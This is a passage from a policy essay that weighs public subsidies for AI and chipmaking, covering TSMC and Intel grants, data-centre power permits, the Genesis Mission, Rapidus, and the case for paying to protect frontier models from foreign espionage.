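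Smaller countries may lose too. In *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies*, Aaronson (2025) finds that nationalist AI policies appear to favour countries that already have the largest technology firms. This makes it less likely that every country can subsidise its way to independence, but it also suggests that the United States has more to gain than most.

### The reply that markets leave gaps

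Supporters of public spending answer that rich companies can still neglect dangers that mainly harm other people. IFP argues that AI developers spend too little on protecting their technology from foreign governments because they are busy racing one another, which it calls "a clear market failure". A developer alone pays for the guards and secure computers that could prevent Chinese spies from stealing a frontier model, but the whole country would lose part of its lead if the model were stolen.

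The same reasoning supports factories outside Taiwan, and Brackett warns that dependence on a few chipmakers also exposes the country to coercion. But the argument supports some programmes much better than others. None of the big programmes above is mainly meant to protect AI companies from spies, which may be the clearest gap. Instead of paying for security, a government can require companies that handle dangerous models to meet strict security standards.

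### What public money has changed

The evidence that subsidies drew TSMC's investment to the United States is mixed. TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020, two years before the CHIPS Act became law, though it expected subsidies. In March 2025 it promised another $100 billion without any new grant, while Trump was threatening tariffs on imported chips. Grants may have made the first factories larger or sped up their construction, but tariffs and American customers would probably have drawn some of that investment anyway.

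Public money probably mattered more to Intel, which needed cash as its revenue fell. Without the money, the company might have cut its factory plans further or sold the factories. But the government could have released the grants under their original terms, so its stake in Intel has added a profit for taxpayers and political influence over the company without increasing chipmaking.

Companies would build most American data centres without federal help. Washington's useful contribution is to get them power sooner, which could be measured by comparing how long similar projects wait for electricity with and without the new permits. The Genesis Mission has more clearly paid for work that would not otherwise have happened, since universities can rarely afford large AI systems and companies have little reason to fund research on rare isotopes. Rapidus would hardly exist without the Japanese government's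 support, but that does not yet show it is a good investment.

So far, public money has probably had the most effect on chip factories and university laboratories, and the least on the companies that build frontier models, which gained their lead mainly with private capital. Governments could do more to protect that lead by preventing espionage and admitting foreign researchers, which would cost far less than building a chip factory.
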